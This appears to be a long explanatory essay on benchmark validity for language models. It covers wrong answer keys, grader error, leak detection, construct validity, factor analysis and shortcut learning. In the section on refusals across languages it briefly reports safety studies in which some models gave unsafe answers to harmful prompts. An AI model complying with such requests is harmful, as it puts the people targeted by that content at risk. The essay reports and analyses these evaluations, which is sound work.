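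Human experts could settle 63 of these. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. One question was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumer spending by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

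Checking only the keys that all the models disagree with still misses most wrong keys. Earlier reviewers had corrected 85 wrong keys among these questions, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. Adding the 29 errors that Yue and Vance were the first to find gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions. The earlier review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions have some kind of error. Writing difficult questions and keeping them secret doesn't prevent errors either. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 and removed five more, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page.

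Models also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, and a person still has to check each case. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models answered questions about images. When two of them were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with the 26 to 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions for which eight candidate answers all agreed, and found that the unanimous answer was wrong 13 to 22% of the time on three benchmarks and 79% of the time on a much harder one. (The study counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the key, so in some of these cases the key may be wrong instead.) Yue and Vance probably got such a clean result because most MMLU questions are easy for today's models.

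Wrong answer keys usually distort models' scores more than their ranking. In *From Small to Large* (2026), one AI model audited the keys of 612 medical questions, and a second tried to defend each key the first had rejected. They ended up rejecting 125. Without those questions, all 12 models tested scored two to three points higher, and their ranking stayed the same except that two models were no longer tied.

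The exception is a model that has memorised the answer key. It gets credit even where the key is wrong, just as a model that remembers `get_annotation` gets credit on the pylint task. This makes faulty questions useful for catching leaks. *Are We Done with MMLU?* suggests that models that match the key's wrong answers may have memorised it. A model could also give the same wrong answer by chance, or because it shares the question-writer's misconception, so a single match is weak evidence of memorisation and it takes a long run of them to make a strong case.

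### When another model does the marking

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong mentions a grader that rejects "4.00" because the answer key has "4". Testers often use a second language model to grade free-text answers. It can handle different wordings but also makes mistakes.

Let p be the share of answers that are really correct, a the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and b the share of correct answers that it fails. Then

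measured score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

If a and b are known from a sample that people have marked, the true share follows:

p = (measured score − a) / (1 − a − b).

With a = 5% and b = 10%, for example, a measured score of 80% corresponds to a true score of about 88%.

Two graders that make similar numbers of mistakes can distort a score by very different amounts. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compares three model graders on about 1,000 short answers. The GPT grader passed 77 answers that should have failed and failed 77 that should have passed. These errors cancelled out, so the pass rate was correct even though about 15% of the marks were wrong. The Qianwen grader wrongly passed 44 answers and wrongly failed 125, which lowered the pass rate by about eight points.

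Combining the three graders did not help. The combination made 156 mistakes, two more than GPT alone. On 89 answers, all three graders were wrong in the same way, so no vote could have corrected them. Panels can work better when the question is simpler. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), graders only had to decide whether a final answer meant the same as a reference answer. On 400 conversations, a panel of 11 models matched human judgments 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single model.

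The correction formula assumes that a and b are the same for every model under test, which may not be true. Anthropic found that its old grading model sometimes failed to produce a usable mark, especially when the model under test had used its tools at length. This lowered scores on two benchmarks about reading charts and scientific figures. A model that worked longer on its answers would have lost more marks than one that replied quickly. Anthropic changed the grader and retested its earlier models.

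### How outsiders can test for leaks

A developer can search its own training data for leaked answers. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, one of those chart benchmarks, and found most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs in its model's training text. Outsiders have to look for signs of exposure in the model's answers instead.

One way to check for leaked answers is to write new questions that match the old ones and see whether scores fall. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 problems that Scale AI commissioned in 2024 in the style of GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little or no drop. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. Anthropic rewrote 100 CharXiv questions by hand, for instance changing a question about the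 second-highest line on a chart to ask about the second-lowest. Claude Mythos Preview and two competitors all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. So although the answers were in its training data, Claude Mythos Preview seems to have gained little from them.

The weak point of this method is the matching. New questions can turn out harder or easier than the old ones by accident, as they did when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test, and that could hide a leak or create the appearance of one. If the rewritten chart questions happened to be a little easier, a model could score higher on them and still have benefited from memory on the originals. It helps to compare the change with that of a model that cannot have seen the old questions, such as one that finished training before anyone published them:

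effect of the leak ≈ (old score − new score) for the suspect model − (old score − new score) for the clean model.

Comparing a model with one that could not have trained on the benchmark cancels out any difference in difficulty that affects both equally. The three models Anthropic compared don't allow this, because all of them could have trained on CharXiv. Anthropic also found many of the images from another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, in its training data, could not write enough matching questions, and left the score out of its report.

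A tester can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training ended. When Jimenez and colleagues tried this in 2023, Claude 2, given the files that needed editing, solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones. Most of the other models also showed little difference. The researchers found this promising, but the models failed nearly all the tasks, so any model that had seen many of the fixes clearly could not use them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about later models that can.

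Dates are stronger evidence against leaked answers when the whole test is newer than the model's training data. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after Claude Mythos Preview's training data ended. Anthropic reports that the model scored 97.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, a gap that leaked solutions can't explain. The graders were three models, two of them Anthropic's, but the third, Google's, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. The exam won't give the same protection against leaks for a model trained on data from later in the year.

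Another way to check for leaked answers is to take away something the task requires. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic ran it with no web access and with the model's extended reasoning turned off, and the model still got 24.0% right. In some of the longer replies, it worked out the answer from general knowledge. Among the short replies, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on what the model had memorised.

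Finally, a tester can ask the model to recite the answer, as OpenAI did with the coding fixes. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that nobody showed it in the conversation, it has almost certainly seen the passage before. This shows exposure but does not measure how much it raised the score, since the model might have solved the task anyway.

A failed probe proves much less than a successful one. The tester may not have found the right prompt, or the developer may have trained the model not to recite its sources. The model may remember only one useful name. Suppose a probe succeeds on one in five of the tasks a model has seen, and never on one it hasn't. If the chance that the model had seen a given task was 50% before the probe, a failure lowers it only to 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or 44%.

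## Does the score measure the ability it is named after?

Even when the marking is correct and no answers have leaked, a benchmark may measure something other than the ability in its name. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. They call what a test is meant to measure a construct, and they say the test has construct validity to the extent that it measures that construct.

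Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) made this complaint about AI benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They compared benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world. They argued that any set of test questions is finite and specific, so it can't represent language understanding in general. Taken strictly, this argument would rule out every exam. The evidence connecting a particular set of questions to a particular ability is what matters in practice.

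### A bias test that rewards careful reading

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, is meant to measure whether a model relies on social stereotypes. It has 58,492 items in 11 categories of bias, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). Each item is a short passage about two people or groups, followed by a question with three options: one of the two, the other, or "Not enough information".

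*BenchMIRT* (September 2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, mentions an item in which a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber. Suppose the question is which of them had trouble with the phone. In the ambiguous version, the passage gives no clue, so the right answer is "Not enough information", and a model that picks the grandfather seems to be relying on a stereotype about age. In the other version, an extra sentence identifies who had trouble, and the model should pick that person.

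Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and other researchers at Stanford University argue that the score partly reflects skill at spotting trick questions. 林 (2026), in *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂*, a Chinese-language news report, explains that a biased model can pass as unbiased by recognising the trick and choosing "Not enough information", while an unbiased model looks biased if it misses the trick.

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 ambiguous items. Model C has strong stereotypes but usually recognizes when the text doesn't give the answer. It answers "Not enough information" 95 times and picks the stereotyped person the other five times. Model D has no stereotypes but often guesses. It answers "Not enough information" 40 times and splits the other 60 answers evenly between the two people. C's accuracy is 95% and D's is 40%, so D looks far more biased. Low accuracy on ambiguous items is therefore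 not a sure sign that a model links stereotypes to groups, although *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts the test to the Philippines, treats it as one.

BBQ also has a separate bias score. For ambiguous items, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives it as

bias score = (1 − U/N) × (2S/(S + T) − 1).

N is the number of answers, U the number of "Not enough information" answers, S the number that pick the stereotyped person and T the number that pick the other person. The first bracket is the error rate. The second bracket ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the errors favour neither person. D gets 0.6 × 0 = 0, which is correct. But C gets only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so it also looks almost unbiased.

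C's low score is accurate if "bias" means how often a model gives stereotyped answers to questions like these, but misleading if it means stereotypes that could affect a short story or a job reference, where nobody offers the option "Not enough information". Multiple-choice answers can miss other kinds of bias too. Ai2's *FairStress* (October 2026) found that models explain their decisions differently for different demographic groups even when the decisions look fair.

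### What BBQ scores go along with

C and D are invented. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether BBQ depends on reasoning among real models by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. It used Spearman's correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

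If BBQ measures bias, it should rank models much as other bias tests do. Psychologists call this convergent validity. It should also resemble tests of other things less closely, which they call discriminant validity. The researchers combined the two checks in one number:

d = average |ρ| between BBQ and the reasoning tests − average |ρ| between BBQ and the other bias tests.

A positive d means BBQ resembles the reasoning tests more. It was positive for BBQ accuracy, which is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

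Other researchers have reached the same result by different methods. Ai2 analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and found that BBQ was much more closely associated with general reasoning than with safety. Desai and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Burnell and others in which BBQ was more closely associated with reasoning than with bias.

This is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends on reasoning, but weaker evidence that it fails to measure bias. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has validated any of these benchmarks, so the other bias tests may be the faulty ones. More capable models may also really be less biased, in which case even a perfect bias test would rank them much as a reasoning test does. A more direct check would use passages in the same form about people to whom no stereotype applies, such as a cousin in a green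 coat and a cousin in a blue one. If D guessed just as often on those, the cause would clearly be poor reading.

The problem extends well beyond BBQ. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Tests of supposedly different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often gave results that agreed as closely as those from two tests of the same ability. Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy to assume that they differ because their names do. In some cases, results agreed more closely between two tests with the same design than between two tests of the same concept. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that developers also describe the same benchmark as measuring different abilities.

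### How benchmark builders justify the names

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how well their builders had connected the tasks to the abilities they named. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then reduced them to 522 by screening out papers that weren't about abilities, had no benchmark with results, or needed audio or video. On 50 papers that people had also labelled, its screening had an F1 score of 84%, a measure that penalises both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

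For each paper, one reviewer answered a set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its builders' claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into fixed categories, and the first checked the sorting.

The team also reviewed 46 randomly chosen papers twice to see how well reviewers agreed. They used the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which removes the agreement that people would reach by picking options at random:

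κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

P is the share of cases in which the reviewers agree, and k is the number of options. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which corresponds to 76% agreement on a question with two options and 64% on one with four. This is only moderate agreement, so the review's percentages are not precise to the decimal places given.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. "Reasoning" was the most common subject, making up 18.5% of the collection.

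Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-English request into a working database query. About 39% included items chosen because they were easy to get. Relying on such items can leave gaps that are hard to notice. For example, AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME problems is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles awkward numbers.

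Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and it counted as evidence if the builders merely suggested that their design captured what users wanted. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, the kind of comparison that raised doubts about BBQ. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so most offered no way to tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

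The review covers papers only up to 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better. Some of its advice is easy to follow. For example, Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing any side skills that a task requires and adjusting the score for them. The questions about the cousins in coats would provide such a test for BBQ.

### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what validity is, and the definition affects how much evidence is enough to establish it. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of validity and asks which suits language models.

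In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct such as reasoning gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things we can observe, which together form a "nomological network". Reasoning is the ability that people use to solve logic puzzles and continue number sequences. It correlates with working memory but only weakly with emotional intelligence. In their view, a reasoning test is valid if its scores fit this pattern.

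Anyone with black-box access can check whether a model's scores across tasks fit an expected pattern, but it is hard to decide which pattern to expect without knowing how the model works. If researchers knew how a model solves logic puzzles, they could work out which other tasks it should be good at. Because they don't, they have to borrow the expected pattern from human psychology.

Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. Anyone who uses a score must therefore argue for that use and give evidence for each step. Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula M ∧ A → I has this form, with a measurement (M) and assumptions (A) supporting a conclusion (I). Concluding from a BBQ score that a model answers most BBQ items correctly requires few assumptions, but using the score to justify screening job applicants with the model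 requires much more support, including an account of what happens to the people it misjudges.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) turns this approach into three questions for policymakers: what exactly is the claim, what did the test involve, and do the two match? Its example is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about general reasoning.

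On this account, opacity weakens particular steps of the argument. For example, an employer who relies on the BBQ score assumes that the model treats a real job application the way it treats a test passage. Nobody can check this by looking inside the model, so the employer has to run more tests or accept the assumption without evidence.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues set the strictest standard in 2004. Under their standard, a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature is real and makes the liquid in the tube expand. For a reasoning benchmark to meet it, something in the model would have to be its reasoning ability and produce its answers. Our poor understanding of models' inner workings matters most here, because nobody can identify such a thing. Freiesleben notes that researchers have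 found internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, but nothing similar for reasoning as a whole.

### Can a network of correlations do the job?

Freiesleben argues for Cronbach and Meehl's network account. Borsboom's account requires showing that abilities exist inside a model, which we can't currently do. Messick and Kane's leaves the ability vague, and Freiesleben points out that even Kane thought claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. The network account also suits AI because it is easy to run dozens of benchmarks on the same models, whereas psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests. The accounts can also be combined, and *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Salaudeen's team, does this by using networks inside a Kane-style argument.

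Freiesleben proposes four steps:

1. Write down the network before building any test. Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which arranges narrow tasks under broad abilities such as reasoning, and those under one general factor.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task, and check that its items represent the task and that two independent benchmarks for the same task agree.
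3. Define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the task scores, and check whether it correlates with other abilities as the network says it should.
4. If it doesn't, change either the tests or the network.

BBQ gives some idea of how well this works. Desai and colleagues did something close to the third step, and the unexpected correlation with reasoning exposed a problem that is easy to miss in a test called a "bias benchmark". But they could not tell from the correlation what to change. Freiesleben accepts that a mismatch may be the fault of the test, the theory or both, and suggests suspecting the benchmark first because benchmark design is still immature. That seems right for BBQ, mainly because anyone who reads the items can see how a careful but biased reader would do well.

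A more serious worry is that a bad benchmark can pass. If every model had memorised some of the test material, and larger models had memorised more of every part, scores on reasoning and working memory would rise together, as the network predicts, even if none of the models could reason. Freiesleben separately requires that the models have not seen the test, which would rule this case out, but outsiders usually can't check whether they have.

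Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if an ability causes the scores, the expected correlations will be among its effects, so they are at least necessary. If no such cause exists, the correlations still give us some reason to use the word for the human ability. This is a reasonable defence of using "reasoning" to summarise what a model does, but it does not support the claim that the model works the way a person does when reasoning.

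So a network is more useful for exposing a bad benchmark than for confirming a good one. Its most informative predictions are that two scores should be unrelated. In the network for humans, reasoning and emotional intelligence are roughly independent. If larger models are better at both, either the tests are flawed or "reasoning" means something different in models. Freiesleben allows for the second possibility, since the theory describes people and may need changes to fit models.

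### Why exams for people don't transfer

Many benchmarks borrow tests designed for people, as well as the theory behind them. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material. Medical licensing exams are a popular choice, and a high score on one can easily lead people to claim that a model has a doctor's expertise. But the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* points out that passing the exam is only a small part of what doctors do.

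A medical exam is useful for assessing people because they tend to learn medical skills together. Someone who knows enough pharmacology to pass has usually spent years in medical training, and has probably also learned to take a history, notice when a patient is confused and ask for help. Passing is therefore some evidence of these other skills, even if the exam doesn't test most of them.

We can put this in numbers. Measure exam results and bedside skill in standard deviations from the average, and let r be the correlation between them. The best straight-line prediction is

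predicted skill = r × exam result.

Suppose the correlation r between exam scores and skill with patients is 0.6 among medical graduates. A graduate who scores two standard deviations above average on the exam should be about 1.2 standard deviations above average with patients. But that correlation comes from how people learn medicine, and models learn in a completely different way. Among models, r might be 0.9 or zero, and the only way to find out is to measure both abilities in a good number of models.

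Exams also leave out whatever nearly every candidate can do, because such questions don't separate good candidates from bad ones. A licensing exam doesn't need to test whether a candidate will remember at the end of a conversation what the patient said at the start. A model may fail at such tasks, and its exam score wouldn't show it.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, in *Position* (2025), argue that researchers should measure the link between score and ability for medical benchmarks instead of assuming it. They say that developers build these benchmarks more or less arbitrarily from licensing questions. In proof-of-concept experiments, they used real clinical data to check popular medical benchmarks and found significant gaps in construct validity. These gaps make the exam score a poor guide to how well a model does with real patients, but they don't show that models do badly.

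The skills that go together in a model may not match the abilities named in human psychology. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) quotes the view that AI models quite possibly have a very different set of underlying traits from ours, even when they imitate our behaviour.

### What do all the scores have in common?

Factor analysis is a way to look for such traits without deciding on their names first. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904 to explain why children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. The simplest version assumes that one hidden quantity lies behind all the scores:

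score of model m on benchmark b = λ_b × f_m + error.

Here f_m is the model's level of the hidden factor, and λ_b, the loading, is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. If all variables are in standard units, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations.

Researchers judge whether one factor is enough by looking at the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation that one successive combination of benchmarks accounts for. If ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3 and the other nine are 0.3 each. The total is 10, so a single number per model captures 73% of the variation.

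Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied this to refusals in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They gave 61 model configurations 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages and found that the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. They concluded that models refuse different kinds of harmful requests mainly through one shared mechanism. On a second set of prompts, the ratio was 3.31, barely above their threshold of 3.

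The 61 configurations amount to fewer than 61 independent cases, because they come from five model families and include the same models at up to four randomness settings. One family, Grok, gave unsafe answers to up to 28.1% of prompts, while no configuration from another family exceeded 11.8%. That gap alone could produce much of a dominant factor. Zhang and colleagues cite studies of models' internals that point to a shared mechanism, but the factor describes differences between models and can't show how any one of them works.

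*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one factor was not enough to explain results on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The analysis couldn't identify the extra factors, but Ai2's results suggest that one may involve copyright. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", and these were much less closely tied to safety than requests for phishing emails were.

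Across its 16 benchmarks, Ai2 found two main factors, which it called safety and general reasoning. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was for, and the same two factors appeared each time Ai2 repeated it. The factors also helped to explain the results on WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, for example of biological agents. Ai2 counted refusing or failing to supply this knowledge as the right response, and models with stronger general reasoning did worse. Including WMDP in an average of safety scores would therefore lower a model's average partly because the model was knowledgeable.

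### Ability or size?

A general factor across models may largely reflect how big the models are, rather than something like general intelligence. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, reports that a model's estimated ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. The models with published weights in Desai's study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion weights. In a group that varied this much in size, the largest models would probably be better than the smallest at almost everything, so almost any two tests of skill would correlate.

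The same thing happens with children. Among pupils aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. To see whether two scores are related apart from size, we can calculate a partial correlation:

r(xy, given size) = (r_xy − r_xs r_ys) / √((1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²)).

Suppose reasoning and coding scores correlate at 0.85, and each correlates at 0.9 with the logarithm of model size. The partial correlation between them, controlling for size, is (0.85 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.21, so two abilities that looked nearly identical are only loosely related among models of the same size.

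Desai and colleagues may have found capability benchmarks hard to tell apart because knowledge and reasoning scores rise together as models grow, even if the two abilities are quite distinct. Growth would also raise BBQ accuracy and reasoning scores together, but it would do the same for any other bias test that depended on general skill. The safest conclusion is therefore that BBQ accuracy depends on general skill more than scores on the other bias tests do.

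Simply subtracting the effect of size would go too far, because larger models may well reason better, and that improvement is part of what a reasoning test should pick up. A 2026 proposal called the structured capabilities model instead treats size as a cause of the abilities, and the abilities as causes of the scores. In outline:

ability k of model m = a_k + b_k × log(size of m) + u_mk

score of m on benchmark b = Σ_k λ_bk × (ability k of m) + error.

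The first line works like a scaling law and the second is ordinary factor analysis. The term u_mk is how much better or worse model m is at ability k than its size would predict. If two abilities have clearly different u values across many models, that is some reason to treat them as separate, even if both grow with size.

The approach requires the size of each model, which the companies with the strongest models often keep secret. Like size, better training data and letting a model work longer on each answer can raise many scores at once. If the equations leave these out, their effects end up in the u terms and make separate abilities look related again. The analysis also doesn't name the factors, so someone still has to read the items with the highest loadings and decide whether "reasoning" fairly describes what they have in common.

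## Can correct answers show how a model reaches them?

Even if a benchmark measures the ability it is named after, a model could exercise that ability in many ways. A high score on repair tasks, for example, doesn't establish that the model works as a programmer would, though people often take it as a sign of this. Answers alone can't establish how a model reaches them, for two reasons.

A finite set of answers fits many functions. A function here pairs every possible question with an answer. Suppose a model answers 500 yes-or-no questions correctly, and only ten other questions exist. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer those ten, so 1,024 functions fit the same perfect score, and only one of them is right on all 510 questions. In practice, there is no limit to the number of further questions.

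The other reason is that there are many ways to compute any one function. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one person might add them one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, and their totals would also match if the list ended at any other number. The neuroscientist David Marr made the distinction between what a system computes and how it does so famous around 1980. Of his three levels, the "computational" level is what the system works out, the "algorithmic" level is the steps and internal representations it uses, and the third is the hardware. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues apply this to AI in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026). A model can match people at the computational level by solving the same task, yet use a different algorithm to solve it.

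Two models that compute different functions will answer some new question differently, but no question can distinguish models that compute the same function in different ways. Barez and colleagues warn that two models may have identical input–output behaviour even though one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the test but is not the ability the test was meant to measure. Their warning holds only if "identical" means identical on the inputs tried so far, because a brittle shortcut must give a wrong answer on some input.

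*SIFT* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning drives their answers, states this limit as a short theorem. Let R(M) be the responses of a mechanism M to every test applied, and let g be a detector that uses only those responses. If R(M₁) = R(M₂), then g(R(M₁)) = g(R(M₂)), so no such detector can tell the two mechanisms apart. Distinguishing them requires a further test to which they respond differently.

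In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. It could keep up any hour-long conversation just by looking up its replies. Block concluded that all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

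Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would be too large. If the person typing had just ten sensible remarks to choose from at each of 100 turns, the table would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine proves a point of logic but is not a serious theory of how a model answers a wide range of new questions. A table of answers to one published benchmark, however, would be small enough to store, which is why leaked answers matter. The practical worry is that a model may use a shortcut, which takes far less storage than a table but still falls short of the real ability.

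### Two rules and one new item

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding the sentences, or by using a much cruder rule that answers yes whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.

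If we swap the two people, the first sentence becomes "The actor was paid by the judge". It no longer follows that the actor paid the judge, but the words still overlap, so the crude rule still gives "yes" while the other rule gives "no".

We can put a number on how much an item tells us:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this answer under rule 1) / (chance of this answer under rule 2).

Suppose a model that uses meaning would get the swapped item right 90% of the time, and a model that uses word overlap would get it right 5% of the time by accident. A right answer then multiplies the odds that the model uses meaning rather than word overlap by 18. But if both rules are equally likely to give the right answer on an item, a right answer leaves the odds unchanged. A thousand more items of that kind would make the score more precise but give no evidence about which rule the model uses.

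MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, had few items that could distinguish between the rules. In its training examples, 2,158 cases supported the overlap rule and 261 contradicted it, so the rule was right 89% of the time where it applied. McCoy and colleagues therefore used sentence templates to build HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. The overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer on half of the pairs.

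"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested whether four models that had scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI could tell if one sentence implied another. When it did, the models were nearly always right. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

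HANS was also harder for people than MNLI. Online workers got 76% right, but they did about equally well whether the answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so they were evidently not relying on word overlap.

Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data mostly fixed the problem, though sometimes by teaching the model a new shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers left out the passive sentences whose answer was yes but kept many whose answer was no. BERT then scored 0% on the missing kind, probably because it had learned to answer no to every passive sentence. A model that did this would get the swapped judge-and-actor item right. Passing that item can therefore rule out word overlap, but it doesn't show that a model understands the sentence. Passing both the original and swapped items would rule out both shortcuts, but not every other possible rule.

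BERT dates from 2018, and today's leading models would probably get these sentences right. The experiment is still useful because the researchers could compare the model's answers with those that a shortcut, written down in advance, would give.

### Equal scores from the same training

Chance can decide which rule a model learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small component that gives the final answer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the HANS items that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work in which the copies that relied on word overlap also lay in a different region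 of the space of possible weights.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The developer gets one of these models more or less at random and can't tell which one from its held-out score.

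Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ImageNet the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs hardly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test.

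This fits the earlier finding that ImageNet rankings carry over to new photographs. The systems in that study differed by many points, but the 50 copies scored almost the same, so they had no real ranking to carry over.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the data reward a shortcut. For example, one skin-cancer model relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the ink raised its score, so any well-trained copy would tend to use it too. With underspecification, a copy that uses a sound rule scores as well as one that doesn't. Passing results for one copy may not apply to the next, so a developer has to repeat the stress tests on every new copy.

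Training a leading language model costs too much for anyone to make 50 copies and compare them, but we can compare different models with similar scores. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) did this on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on GPQA. Pairs of models that scored above 60% gave different answers to 16–38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17–32% of the GPQA questions. Even models with nearly equal scores often disagreed. These disagreements show that the models compute different functions, but they are weaker evidence that the models reason differently, because two models could reason alike and know different facts.

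### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A test can also separate two skills that nearly always go together in people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

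They call a set of questions S a "keystone" if only a person who understands the concept would get all of them right. In symbols, let f* be the correct interpretation of the concept and F the set of interpretations that people actually hold. Then S is a keystone if

f in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f*,

and S contains no more questions than it needs. This guarantee depends on F. If a model's interpretation is one that no person would hold, it can answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere.

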